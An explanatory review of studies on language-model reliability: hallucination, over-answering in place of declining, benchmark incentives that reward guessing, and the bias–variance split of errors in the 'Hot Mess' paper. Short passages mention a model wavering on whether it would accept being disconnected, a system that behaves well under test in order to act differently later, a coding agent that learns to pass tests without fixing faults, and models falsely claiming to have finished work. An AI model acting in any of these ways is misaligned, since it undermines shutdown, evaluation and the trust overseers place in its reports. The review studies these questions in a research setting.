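A single test of the final models could also be misleading. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on one OOD test but 49.7%, no better than guessing, on another that used sentence pairs with similar wording. The largest OLMo2 model did better than OPT on that second test, scoring 69.6%, but worse on a test based on science questions, where it scored 60.7% and OPT scored 76.8%.

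The study covers only one kind of task, and the models learned from at most 128 examples, so some of the variation may be specific to fine-tuning with very little data. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during pretraining. Even so, the results give developers little reason to assume a fine-tuning method that does well on one OOD test will also do well on the shift they expect.

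## Larger language models that decline less and err more

Fine-tuning can change both how often a language model answers and how often its answers are right. Accuracy counts wrong and missing answers alike as failures. If further training replaces missing answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones, accuracy rises but users also see more errors. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in three families of models released between 2020 and 2023. Some newer models give more wrong answers than their predecessors, while others give more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

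### Thirty-two models and five sets of tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. Some were raw, meaning their developers had only pretrained them on text. The others, which the researchers call shaped-up, were also trained to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of their answers. Nine of the shaped-up LLaMA and BLOOM models had an exact raw counterpart, so the researchers could separate the effect of this training from that of size.

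| Tasks | Number | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a set distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's judgements |
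| Transformations | 730 | Extract or rearrange information, such as the drugs in a patient's notes | Length of the texts and how much they differ |

The researchers asked every question in 15 phrasings, which they took or adapted from textbooks, exams and the internet. They turned off the models' random choice of words, so chance contributed little to the differences in responses between phrasings. The models produced about 4.2 million responses.

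The researchers put the five measures of difficulty on one scale by asking people how likely the average person would be to fail each kind of question. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35 out of 100 for difficulty, and finding the largest city within 98 km of Altea, Spain, scores 93.

They then sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, using automatic rules because there were too many to read. A response is avoidant if it gives no answer, whether the model declines, hedges, or produces text unrelated to the question.

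### Errors on easy questions

Models were right less often on questions that people expected to be hard. The correlation was high on all five sets of tasks, except for BLOOM models on addition, so a user's sense of difficulty is a useful guide to how well a model will do.

However, almost no questions were easy enough for the models to answer reliably. The one exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

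Users don't expect these errors. Early models failed at simple sums so regularly that people didn't use them as calculators. But a person who has seen a newer model correctly add two 50-digit numbers will trust it to add 3,913 and 92, and may not check the result.

Zhou and colleagues also scored how closely each model's successes matched how difficult the questions are for humans. A model gets the top score if it is right on everything up to some level of difficulty and wrong on everything above it, because users can then learn where to stop relying on it. Shaped-up models were more accurate than raw ones but scored lower on this measure. The researchers suggest that larger training collections contain more difficult examples, which may dominate training at the expense of simple ones, but they did not test this.

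### Wrong answers in place of no answer

In the GPT family, avoidance fell sharply from the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, a fine-tuned model from 2022. It rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. Correct answers replaced part of the avoidance, and wrong answers replaced the rest. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

Some invented figures show how accuracy can hide this change.

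| Responses | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 70% |
| No answer | 50% | 5% |
| Wrong | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct | 17% | 83% |
| Correct answers as a share of all answers given | 80% | 74% |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, but wrong answers also rise, from 10% to 25% of all responses. The proportion of responses that are either wrong or declined falls from 60% to 30%, and the share of these that are wrong rises from about 17% to 83%.

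Zhou and colleagues measured this share, i/(a + i), where i is the number of incorrect responses and a the number of avoidant ones. It increased greatly as developers used more computation to train the models. The share can rise even while wrong answers become rarer, but the researchers also measured wrong answers as a proportion of all responses. This proportion rose considerably with scale among raw models and did not fall among shaped-up ones. It was also much higher in shaped-up models than in raw ones.

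Zhou and colleagues found only weak correlations between how hard questions were and how often models declined to answer them, and only in a few cases, such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science. Elsewhere avoidance stayed level, or rose at first and then stopped rising, while errors kept increasing. The models did not reliably decline at any level of difficulty, so avoidance did not work as a safeguard. There was also almost no level easy enough for them to be reliably right.

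### Fifteen ways to ask

Robustness to rewording did improve with size and further training. Zhou and colleagues measured it as the probability that a response stays in the same group when the prompt's phrasing changes. They calculated this separately for correct responses and for all others, then rescaled the average of the two to run from 0 to 100.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all 15 phrasings and another in five. Of its 20 correct responses, 15 come from the first question, which it always answers correctly, and five come from the second, which it answers correctly in a third of phrasings. The probability that a correct response stays correct when the phrasing changes is therefore 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.83. All ten failures come from the second question, which the model fails in two thirds of phrasings, so the probability that a failure stays a failure is 0.67.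 The average of the two probabilities is 0.75, halfway between the minimum of 0.5 and the maximum of 1, which gives a score of 50.

Raw models were highly sensitive to phrasing, even on addition, where every wording made the task clear. They answered some easy questions correctly only when given a carefully chosen phrasing. Shaped-up models were more stable, though less so in the LLaMA family, and some variation remained at every level of difficulty. A few phrasings worked unusually well on hard questions but produced more errors on easy ones, so a user who chose a phrasing by testing it on hard problems could get less reliable answers to simple ones.

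### People checking the answers

More wrong answers would matter less if users caught them. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed people questions with the models' responses and asked them to label each response correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The most dangerous mistake, accepting a wrong answer as correct, was rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. On the other tasks, people often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as hard.

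How many errors go undetected depends on both the model and the person checking. If people accepted 30% of wrong answers, they would miss an error in 3% of cases with the earlier model in the example and in 7.5% with the later one. To keep undetected errors at 3%, they would have to accept only 12% of the later model's wrong answers. That is harder when wrong answers are plausible than when they are unrelated text, which a reader can immediately see does not answer the question.

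Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most participants were not experts. A chemist would probably catch more errors in chemistry, but many people use language models for subjects they don't know well.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer an explanation for why models guess. They define a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

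Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. A pretrained model also reproduces how often people state a birthday instead of saying that they don't know it, and so it produces a date anyway. Kalai and colleagues proved that, with at least 99% probability, the error rate on such facts satisfies

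error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The share s indicates how many other facts never appear in the training text. With 100 million examples, 364 possible wrong dates and s = 20%, a well-calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time, even if the training text contains no errors.

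A model can avoid this limit by declining to answer. A program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as an imitation of the training text, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had only pretraining. Further training could remove it, so they had to explain why it usually doesn't.

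They argue that this happens because developers improve models against tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains a hallucination.

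Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets eight of them right. The second model's accuracy is 68% and the first's is 60%, so a developer who chooses by accuracy will release the second, even though it gave 32 wrong answers and the first gave none.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a model has a probability p of being right and loses k points for a wrong answer, its expected score for answering is

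p × 1 − (1 − p) × k.

Declining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if p − (1 − p)k > 0, which rearranges to p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set k/(1 + k) = t and solve for k:

k = t/(1 − t).

| Confidence needed to answer (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (k) |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy scoring) | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a 75% confidence threshold, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, the guessing model in the example scores 68 − 3 × 32 = −28, and the cautious model still scores 60.

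"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends writing the confidence threshold for answering into the instructions of benchmarks that developers already use, such as programming tests, instead of adding more hallucination tests. If the threshold is secret, a model that suits one penalty for wrong answers will do badly under another. Stating it in the question lets one model adjust and do well under every penalty. This only works if the model's confidence tracks how likely it is to be right. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

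The mathematics shows that guessing raises expected scores on these tests, but not how much of the decline in avoidance comes from developers pursuing higher scores. Zhou and colleagues also point to a more direct cause: some developers deliberately trained models never to be evasive, and further training has usually penalised answers that hedge.

### Whether the later models were really less reliable

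Whether the later model is less "reliable", as Zhou and colleagues' title puts it, depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. In the invented example, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k, the earlier model scores 40 − 10k and the later one 70 − 25k. The scores are equal when k = 2, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 67%. Someone solving anagrams for fun can spot a wrong answer and loses almost nothing, so the later model is better for them. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the scores are −50 and −155. The earlier model is then less harmful, but the user would be better off using neither.

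Zhou and colleagues also report that much of the avoidance in raw models consisted of text that nobody could interpret as an answer. Users can easily disregard such text, so it does less harm than a plausible error, but it was not caution, and it is no evidence that the models could tell which questions were beyond them. Shaped-up models more often replied that they did not know the answer, which is an improvement, but the pattern was inconsistent and too weak to offset the overall fall in avoidance. Avoidance also fell between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, a comparison less open to this objection because both models had gone through further training.

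Other criticisms concern the choice of models and tasks. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), the computational linguist Pablo Haya points out that the journal published the paper more than a year after receiving it in June 2023. By then OpenAI had released o1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Haya tried some of the paper's example questions on an early version of o1 and found that it did significantly better where GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, notes that anagrams, long additions and distances between cities are especially hard for language models and that few people use them for such tasks.

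In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples in which o1 and three other models from 2024 still failed in the same ways. For instance, the early version of o1 unscrambled "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" for the letters "myyum", which make "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, o1 models worked for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Haya's trial and these examples show that reasoning helped on some questions but did not eliminate the problem. They do not measure how often such errors occur.

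### Newer models on factual questions

The clearest measurements for recent models come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI systems. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no access to search or other tools. They are told that declining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident. Zhou and colleagues asked plain questions without this advice.

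Another language model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect)/all questions,

which is the penalty rule with k = 1, so answering pays only above 50% confidence. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct. This is Zhou and colleagues' ratio with partly correct answers added to the denominator.

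In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The developers used the results of leading models to keep the questions hard, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower.

The table adds 2026 results from several sources. Those for GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, those for Claude Fable 5.1 from a later snapshot of the same source, and those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 from CodingFleet. Claude Fable 5.2 was tested on a revised version of the test, which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes. The percentages of wrong answers and three of the hallucination rates are calculated from the published figures, so rounding may shift them by a point or two. The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does.

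| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 20% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), revised test | 79% | 12% | 57% |

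In 2025, GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers and more than twice as many wrong ones as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model. GPT-5 is the better choice only for a user who thinks a wrong answer does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. Jackson and colleagues compared the scores with a general index of capability and found that strong models did not reliably score well. The older Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than several newer models that beat it on most other tests.

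A model's hallucination rate can rise even as it gives fewer wrong answers. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 81% to 86%, but wrong answers fell from 49% of questions to 37%, because GPT-5.5 answered many more questions correctly. It declined a slightly smaller share of the questions it did not answer correctly, but there were fewer of them. GPT-5.5 still gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4.7.

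Claude Fable 5.2 also seems to have improved on both measures. Its share of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1's, and it gave half as many wrong answers. The scores come from different versions of the test and are not strictly comparable, but the revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so the comparison probably understates the gain.

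A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In the later 2026 snapshot of the original test, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. To reach this figure, it must have given no answer, or a partly correct one, to almost every question it did not get right. Large models can have low rates too. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had rates of 4% on the revised test at some settings, so at most about 4% of their responses were wrong. Carbon's overall score at that setting was no higher than 64, so it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. Users who mainly want to avoid errors might prefer Carbon, but Fable would give them more right answers.

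### Successors that made more false claims

Anthropic reports two recent cases of the trade-off that Zhou and colleagues described, both on the public questions in AA-Omniscience. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives the model's accuracy as 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and its rate of wrong answers as 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points, Opus 5 gave about 17 more answers per 100 questions, of which on balance 11 were right and six wrong. That is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 11/6, or about 1.8, times the credit for a right one. For a user who wants answers only above 75% confidence, the penalty is three times the credit, and Opus 5 did worse.

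Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the same kind of change. The model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its score, correct minus incorrect answers as a share of all questions, was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. This score subtracts one point for each incorrect answer, and at that penalty the extra correct and incorrect answers roughly cancelled out. Any higher penalty would favour the older model.

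In conversations like those on ChatGPT, the error rates of OpenAI's models rose from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell with GPT-5.2 Thinking. According to AIgazine's account of an OpenAI system card, the share of claims that were incorrect went from 1.1% to 1.5% and then to 0.8%, while the share of responses with at least one major error went from 7.3% to 8.8% and then to 5.8%. The response rates are much higher because one response can contain many claims, and they are more relevant to a user who needs the whole response to be right.

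Some reported reductions in errors don't show whether a model answered more questions correctly or only declined more often. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, a small GPT-5 model gave wrong answers about 26% of the time, compared with about 75% for the older o4-mini. Without the share of correct answers, we can't tell how much of this reduction came from declining. The same is true of OpenAI's statement, reported in AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026), that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions.

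A new model can also make more false claims of one kind and fewer of another. Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers from memory than Mythos 5, but Anthropic found that in simulated conversations and tasks it misreported the contents of files and users' requests significantly less than earlier models did. It also claimed less often to have finished work that it had not finished. Developers who want to know whether a new model makes fewer false claims therefore have to test both what it recalls and what it reports about the material it is given.

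## How the random share of errors changes with model size and task difficulty

A user can catch a language model's error by asking again if the answer varies between attempts, but not if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how the share of error that is random in this way changes with model size and task difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the random share of error fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones.

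### Splitting error into bias² and variance

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question ten times, and the right answer is A. Write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The average of the ten lists shows how often the model chose each option. The average squared distance between the model's answers and the right one then splits exactly into two parts:

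error = bias² + variance.

Bias² is the squared distance from the average list to the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance from the individual answers to the average list.

If the right answer is A and the model answers A six times, B three times and C once, the average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), and bias² is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. Every wrong answer is at a squared distance of 2 from the right one, so the total error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.80 and the variance is the remaining 0.54. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, here 0.54/0.80, or 68%.

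| Ten answers (A is right) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
| A six times, B three times, C once | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 68% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

Each successive row of the table shows a better model with higher incoherence. Variance rises at first and then falls, because it is zero both for a model that always makes the same mistake and for one that is always right.

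For a whole set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a related split of the error based on the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. They report the same general patterns with squared distances.

The share can also rise while random error becomes rarer, as in this invented pair of models.

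| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 62% |

The larger model has a fifth less random error. Its incoherence is higher only because its systematic error fell much further, by five sixths.

### The models and tasks

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. They did this work in summer 2025, so much stronger models now exist. The tasks were:

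- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 5,700 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Both are multiple choice.
- SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes faults in real software and automatic tests check the result.
- Questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different sets of worked examples before the question and made three attempts with each set. The variance on these two tests therefore reflects sensitivity to the examples as well as the random choice of words.

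For software, the error on each automatic test is split into bias² and variance. If an agent passes a test in a fraction q of its runs, bias² is (1 − q)² and variance is q(1 − q), so incoherence, the variance's share of the error, is q. If the agent improves from passing in 20% of runs to passing in 80%, its variance is 0.16 at both pass rates, but its incoherence rises from 20% to 80%.

### Longer reasoning

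Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long each model reasoned about them on average. In every set of tasks, incoherence was higher on questions with longer reasoning, and on SWE-bench it was higher on tasks where the agent took more actions. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had almost the same incoherence for a given length of reasoning, although the larger ones were more accurate.

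On GPQA, bias² and variance both increased with the length of reasoning, and variance increased faster. Random error therefore increased both in absolute terms and as a share of all errors on questions that took longer.

On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. They also asked the safety questions without answer options and measured how much the replies varied in meaning, using a program that converts text into lists of numbers. With few exceptions, replies varied more when the reasoning was longer. The researchers could not measure bias on these open questions because there was no single correct reply.

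### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, the researchers gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Performance improved with size in every group. Incoherence, the random share of errors, fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest. The researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

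The difference came from the variance, which fell much more slowly on the hardest questions than on the easy ones, while bias² fell at a similar rate in all groups. For example, if bias² is proportional to N^(−0.3) and variance to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of parameters, a model ten times larger has half the bias² but four fifths of the variance.

Results were similar on GPQA and for two other model families, Gemma3 and Llama3, except that Llama3's incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions. Across both benchmarks, reasoning length predicted Qwen3's incoherence better than model size did.

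In their blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues write that bias and variance both drop as models grow. A user who gives the same questions to a larger model should therefore see fewer random errors, though the improvement is smaller on hard questions. But people often use a better model for harder work, and random error increases with difficulty, so they could see as many random errors as before, or more.

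Some of the fall in incoherence on easy questions may come from errors in the benchmark's answer key. When the official answer is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer is counted as systematically wrong.

### A network that imitates an optimiser

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b).

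Here x is a position described by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and A sets the shape of the bowl, which curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The program moves downhill in steps of fixed length. The researchers generated 20,000 such paths, and the networks learned to predict the next step from the current position. Each network then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

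Larger networks did better, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to follow a long path reliably. Smaller networks eventually lost the path and stopped making progress, which kept their variance down.

Unlike in the other experiments, variance here measures how much the end points differ between starting points. Running a network again from the same starting point would not reduce this variance, because the networks always output the most probable next symbol and would repeat the same path.

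### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging several answers to the same question reduces random error and leaves systematic error unchanged. For an average of E independent answers,

error = bias² + variance/E.

Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. In the invented pair above, averaging eight answers from the larger model would cut its variance from 0.08 to 0.01, its total error from 0.13 to 0.06, and its incoherence from 62% to 17%. Averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent that has already deleted a file or sent a message usually can't start over.

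Lower incoherence does not always help the user. If a model gives the right answer, A, 40% of the time and a wrong answer, B, 60% of the time, a majority vote over enough attempts will return B almost every time. Voting makes the system more consistent on this question, but it also makes it almost always wrong, while a user who asks once is right 40% of the time.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, give the condition for voting to help. If p is the share of right answers and w is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most common wrong option, the right answer leads by

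p − w(1 − p).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p = 40%, and a share w of its wrong answers are the same. If w = 50%, the correct answer leads the most common wrong answer by 40% − 30% = 10 points, and more votes help. If w = 90%, the lead is 40% − 54% = −14 points, and more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Asking the same model again changes neither p nor w. Shen and Yao collected 20 answers to each question and found that when the vote failed, the wrong answers often agreed. They agreed more in larger models and in models trained to reason.

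Some models vary so little between runs that repeating them has almost no effect. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested how well language models predicted individual people's votes. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and a Llama model did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error for the worst-served group.

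Asking different models can help when asking the same model again doesn't. Shen and Yao studied questions on which Qwen3-8B changed its answer during its reasoning. On one benchmark, a panel of three more Qwen3-8B attempts led to the right answer 19% of the time, compared with 54% for a panel of three different models. The other models included much larger ones, so part of the gain may come from their greater ability rather than their independence.

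Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets, which let models write more before answering, raised accuracy and slightly lowered incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that the extra room may help models correct more of their own mistakes, but developers don't publish enough about how the budgets work to confirm this.

### Whether the share is the right thing to measure

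RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the random share of errors is a poor guide to how a model behaves. A model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand would count as extremely incoherent even though it rarely errs, and a broken program that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent.

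Hägele and colleagues reply in the revised blog post that they want to know what kind of errors models make, separately from how many they make. This is reasonable to study because random and systematic errors call for different remedies. But a reader who takes "more incoherent" to mean "more erratic" will often be wrong, as the invented pair and the software example show.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency gave the opposite trend. It also found cases where error-incoherence is counterintuitive. The logarithmic version is especially sensitive to which answer is most common. Suppose a model that answers with a single letter chooses A six times, B three times and C once. When A is right, the logarithmic version attributes almost 100% of the error to variance, compared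 with 68% for the version based on squared distances. By this measure, a model can therefore become much more incoherent on a question just because the right answer overtakes a wrong one as its most common choice.

The claim about size also depends on which results are counted. RobertM notes that incoherence fell with size for Gemma3 on four of five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly on the hardest, and considers the upward slopes for Qwen3 to be noise. Some of the evidence that more intelligent systems are more incoherent is weak. One setting where this pattern appeared was an earlier survey of 15 people, which measured impressions rather than errors: some ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Hägele and colleagues themselves describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

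### Whether longer reasoning causes random errors

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain why incoherence rises with length. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each GPQA question at the median length, so the shorter and longer halves covered the same questions. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was much higher in the longer one. They found the same on SWE-bench when they divided the runs by the number of actions.

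This rules out the simplest explanation, that the longer answers came from harder questions, but it does not show that length itself causes random errors. A model may write more on a particular attempt because it is uncertain which option to choose. On some questions, a short argument may support only one option while a long one can support several. Raising the reasoning budget is a more direct test, because the researchers set the budget themselves, and doing so slightly lowered incoherence for most models. The results best fit the explanation that long reasoning is a sign of the model's uncertainty.

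*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests a different kind of consistency, whether a model's probability estimates agree with one another as the laws of probability require. Across 130 problems and seven models, prompt wordings that drew out more reasoning did not change how consistent the estimates were, and the two most consistent models reasoned the least.

### What random errors reveal about goals

Hägele and colleagues asked whether future AI systems are more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to fail in ways that serve no goal. They argue that a system with a wrong goal would repeatedly produce the same unwanted outcome, which would appear as bias. Because variance makes up much of the error on long tasks, they expect failures that resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal.

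Variance is less closely connected to goals than this suggests. Systematic error can come from a lack of ability, as it did in the smallest networks that imitated the optimiser. RobertM points out that those networks were not pursuing a different goal. Varied behaviour can also serve a fixed goal, as when a good poker player bluffs at random. A system that behaved well during tests so that it could act differently later would show neither bias nor variance in those tests.

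Hägele and colleagues describe a case in which errors could become more systematic as models improve. They divide bias into a failure to do what training rewarded and a difference between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Greater capability should reduce the failure, along with variance, but it does not correct a badly chosen reward. For example, if developers reward a coding agent only for passing tests, a more capable agent may get better at passing them without fixing the fault. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks did not involve a serious mismatch of this kind, so their results can't show how large this source of error would be elsewhere.

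One of the researchers replied to RobertM's post and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for systems much more intelligent than people. The researcher also conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The measure does not cover how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other.

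The researchers then revised the blog post. They replaced the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with one that refers only to errors, and described the link with longer reasoning as their most robust finding. They kept the prediction about industrial accidents, but now call their results "a piece of evidence" for it.

### When wrong answers agree

Later experiments found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, which seems to contradict the finding that errors become more random. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers would match.

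This probability was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). On the hardest part of GPQA, it rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they erred on fewer and different questions. But the pattern also held among questions on which the model erred at least twice both with and without reasoning, in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions.

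The two findings are compatible, because error-incoherence depends on accuracy as well as on how varied the wrong answers are. With squared distances, incoherence on a single question equals

[1 + p − c(1 − p)]/2,

where p is the share of right answers and c is the probability that two wrong answers agree. Suppose reasoning raises p from 40% to 60% and c from 60% to 75%. Incoherence then rises from 52% to 65%, although the wrong answers are more alike. Variance falls from 0.62 to 0.52.

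Althoubi expected voting to help less when models reasoned, since wrong answers that agree are harder to outvote. But voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on a set of mathematics problems, whether or not the models reasoned. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the attempts were right, from 37% to 14% on average over the ten comparisons.

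Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found another case in which variation shrank but made up a larger share of the total. The study compares the probabilities that Qwen3 models give to each possible next word or piece of a word with those of a larger model. It splits the squared disagreement into an average gap and the variation around that gap. Both parts were smaller in the model with 14 billion parameters than in the one with 1.7 billion, but the share due to variation rose from 31% to 49%. Because this variation is across possible next words rather than repeated answers, the result supports the general pattern but does not replicate Hägele and colleagues' experiment.

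The same study found that one false claim made another more likely, and that this effect was relatively stronger in larger models. In the smallest model, the next claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.71 times in a model with eight billion parameters. But the share of claims that were false after a true one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one, so the share after a false one also fell, from about 80% to about 50%.

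### Newer models

Graham and colleagues tested whether recent models contradict themselves, which is closer to the everyday meaning of incoherence. They wrote 175 short, clear questions, most of which had high stakes or an obviously better answer, so a consistent model would have little reason to vary its answers. They asked a model each question 20 times, and another language model grouped the answers so that no one could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. Refusing every time counted as consistent.

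They measured the spread of the answers by

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. H is zero if all 20 answers are compatible. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which included Claude Fable, averaged 0.06, equivalent to about 1.06 equally common positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions.

Narrow fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 much less consistent. The original model described itself in the same way all 20 times, but a version fine-tuned to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored consistency in the versions where the researchers tried it. They designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions, so newer models' good scores do not show that those models are consistent in general.

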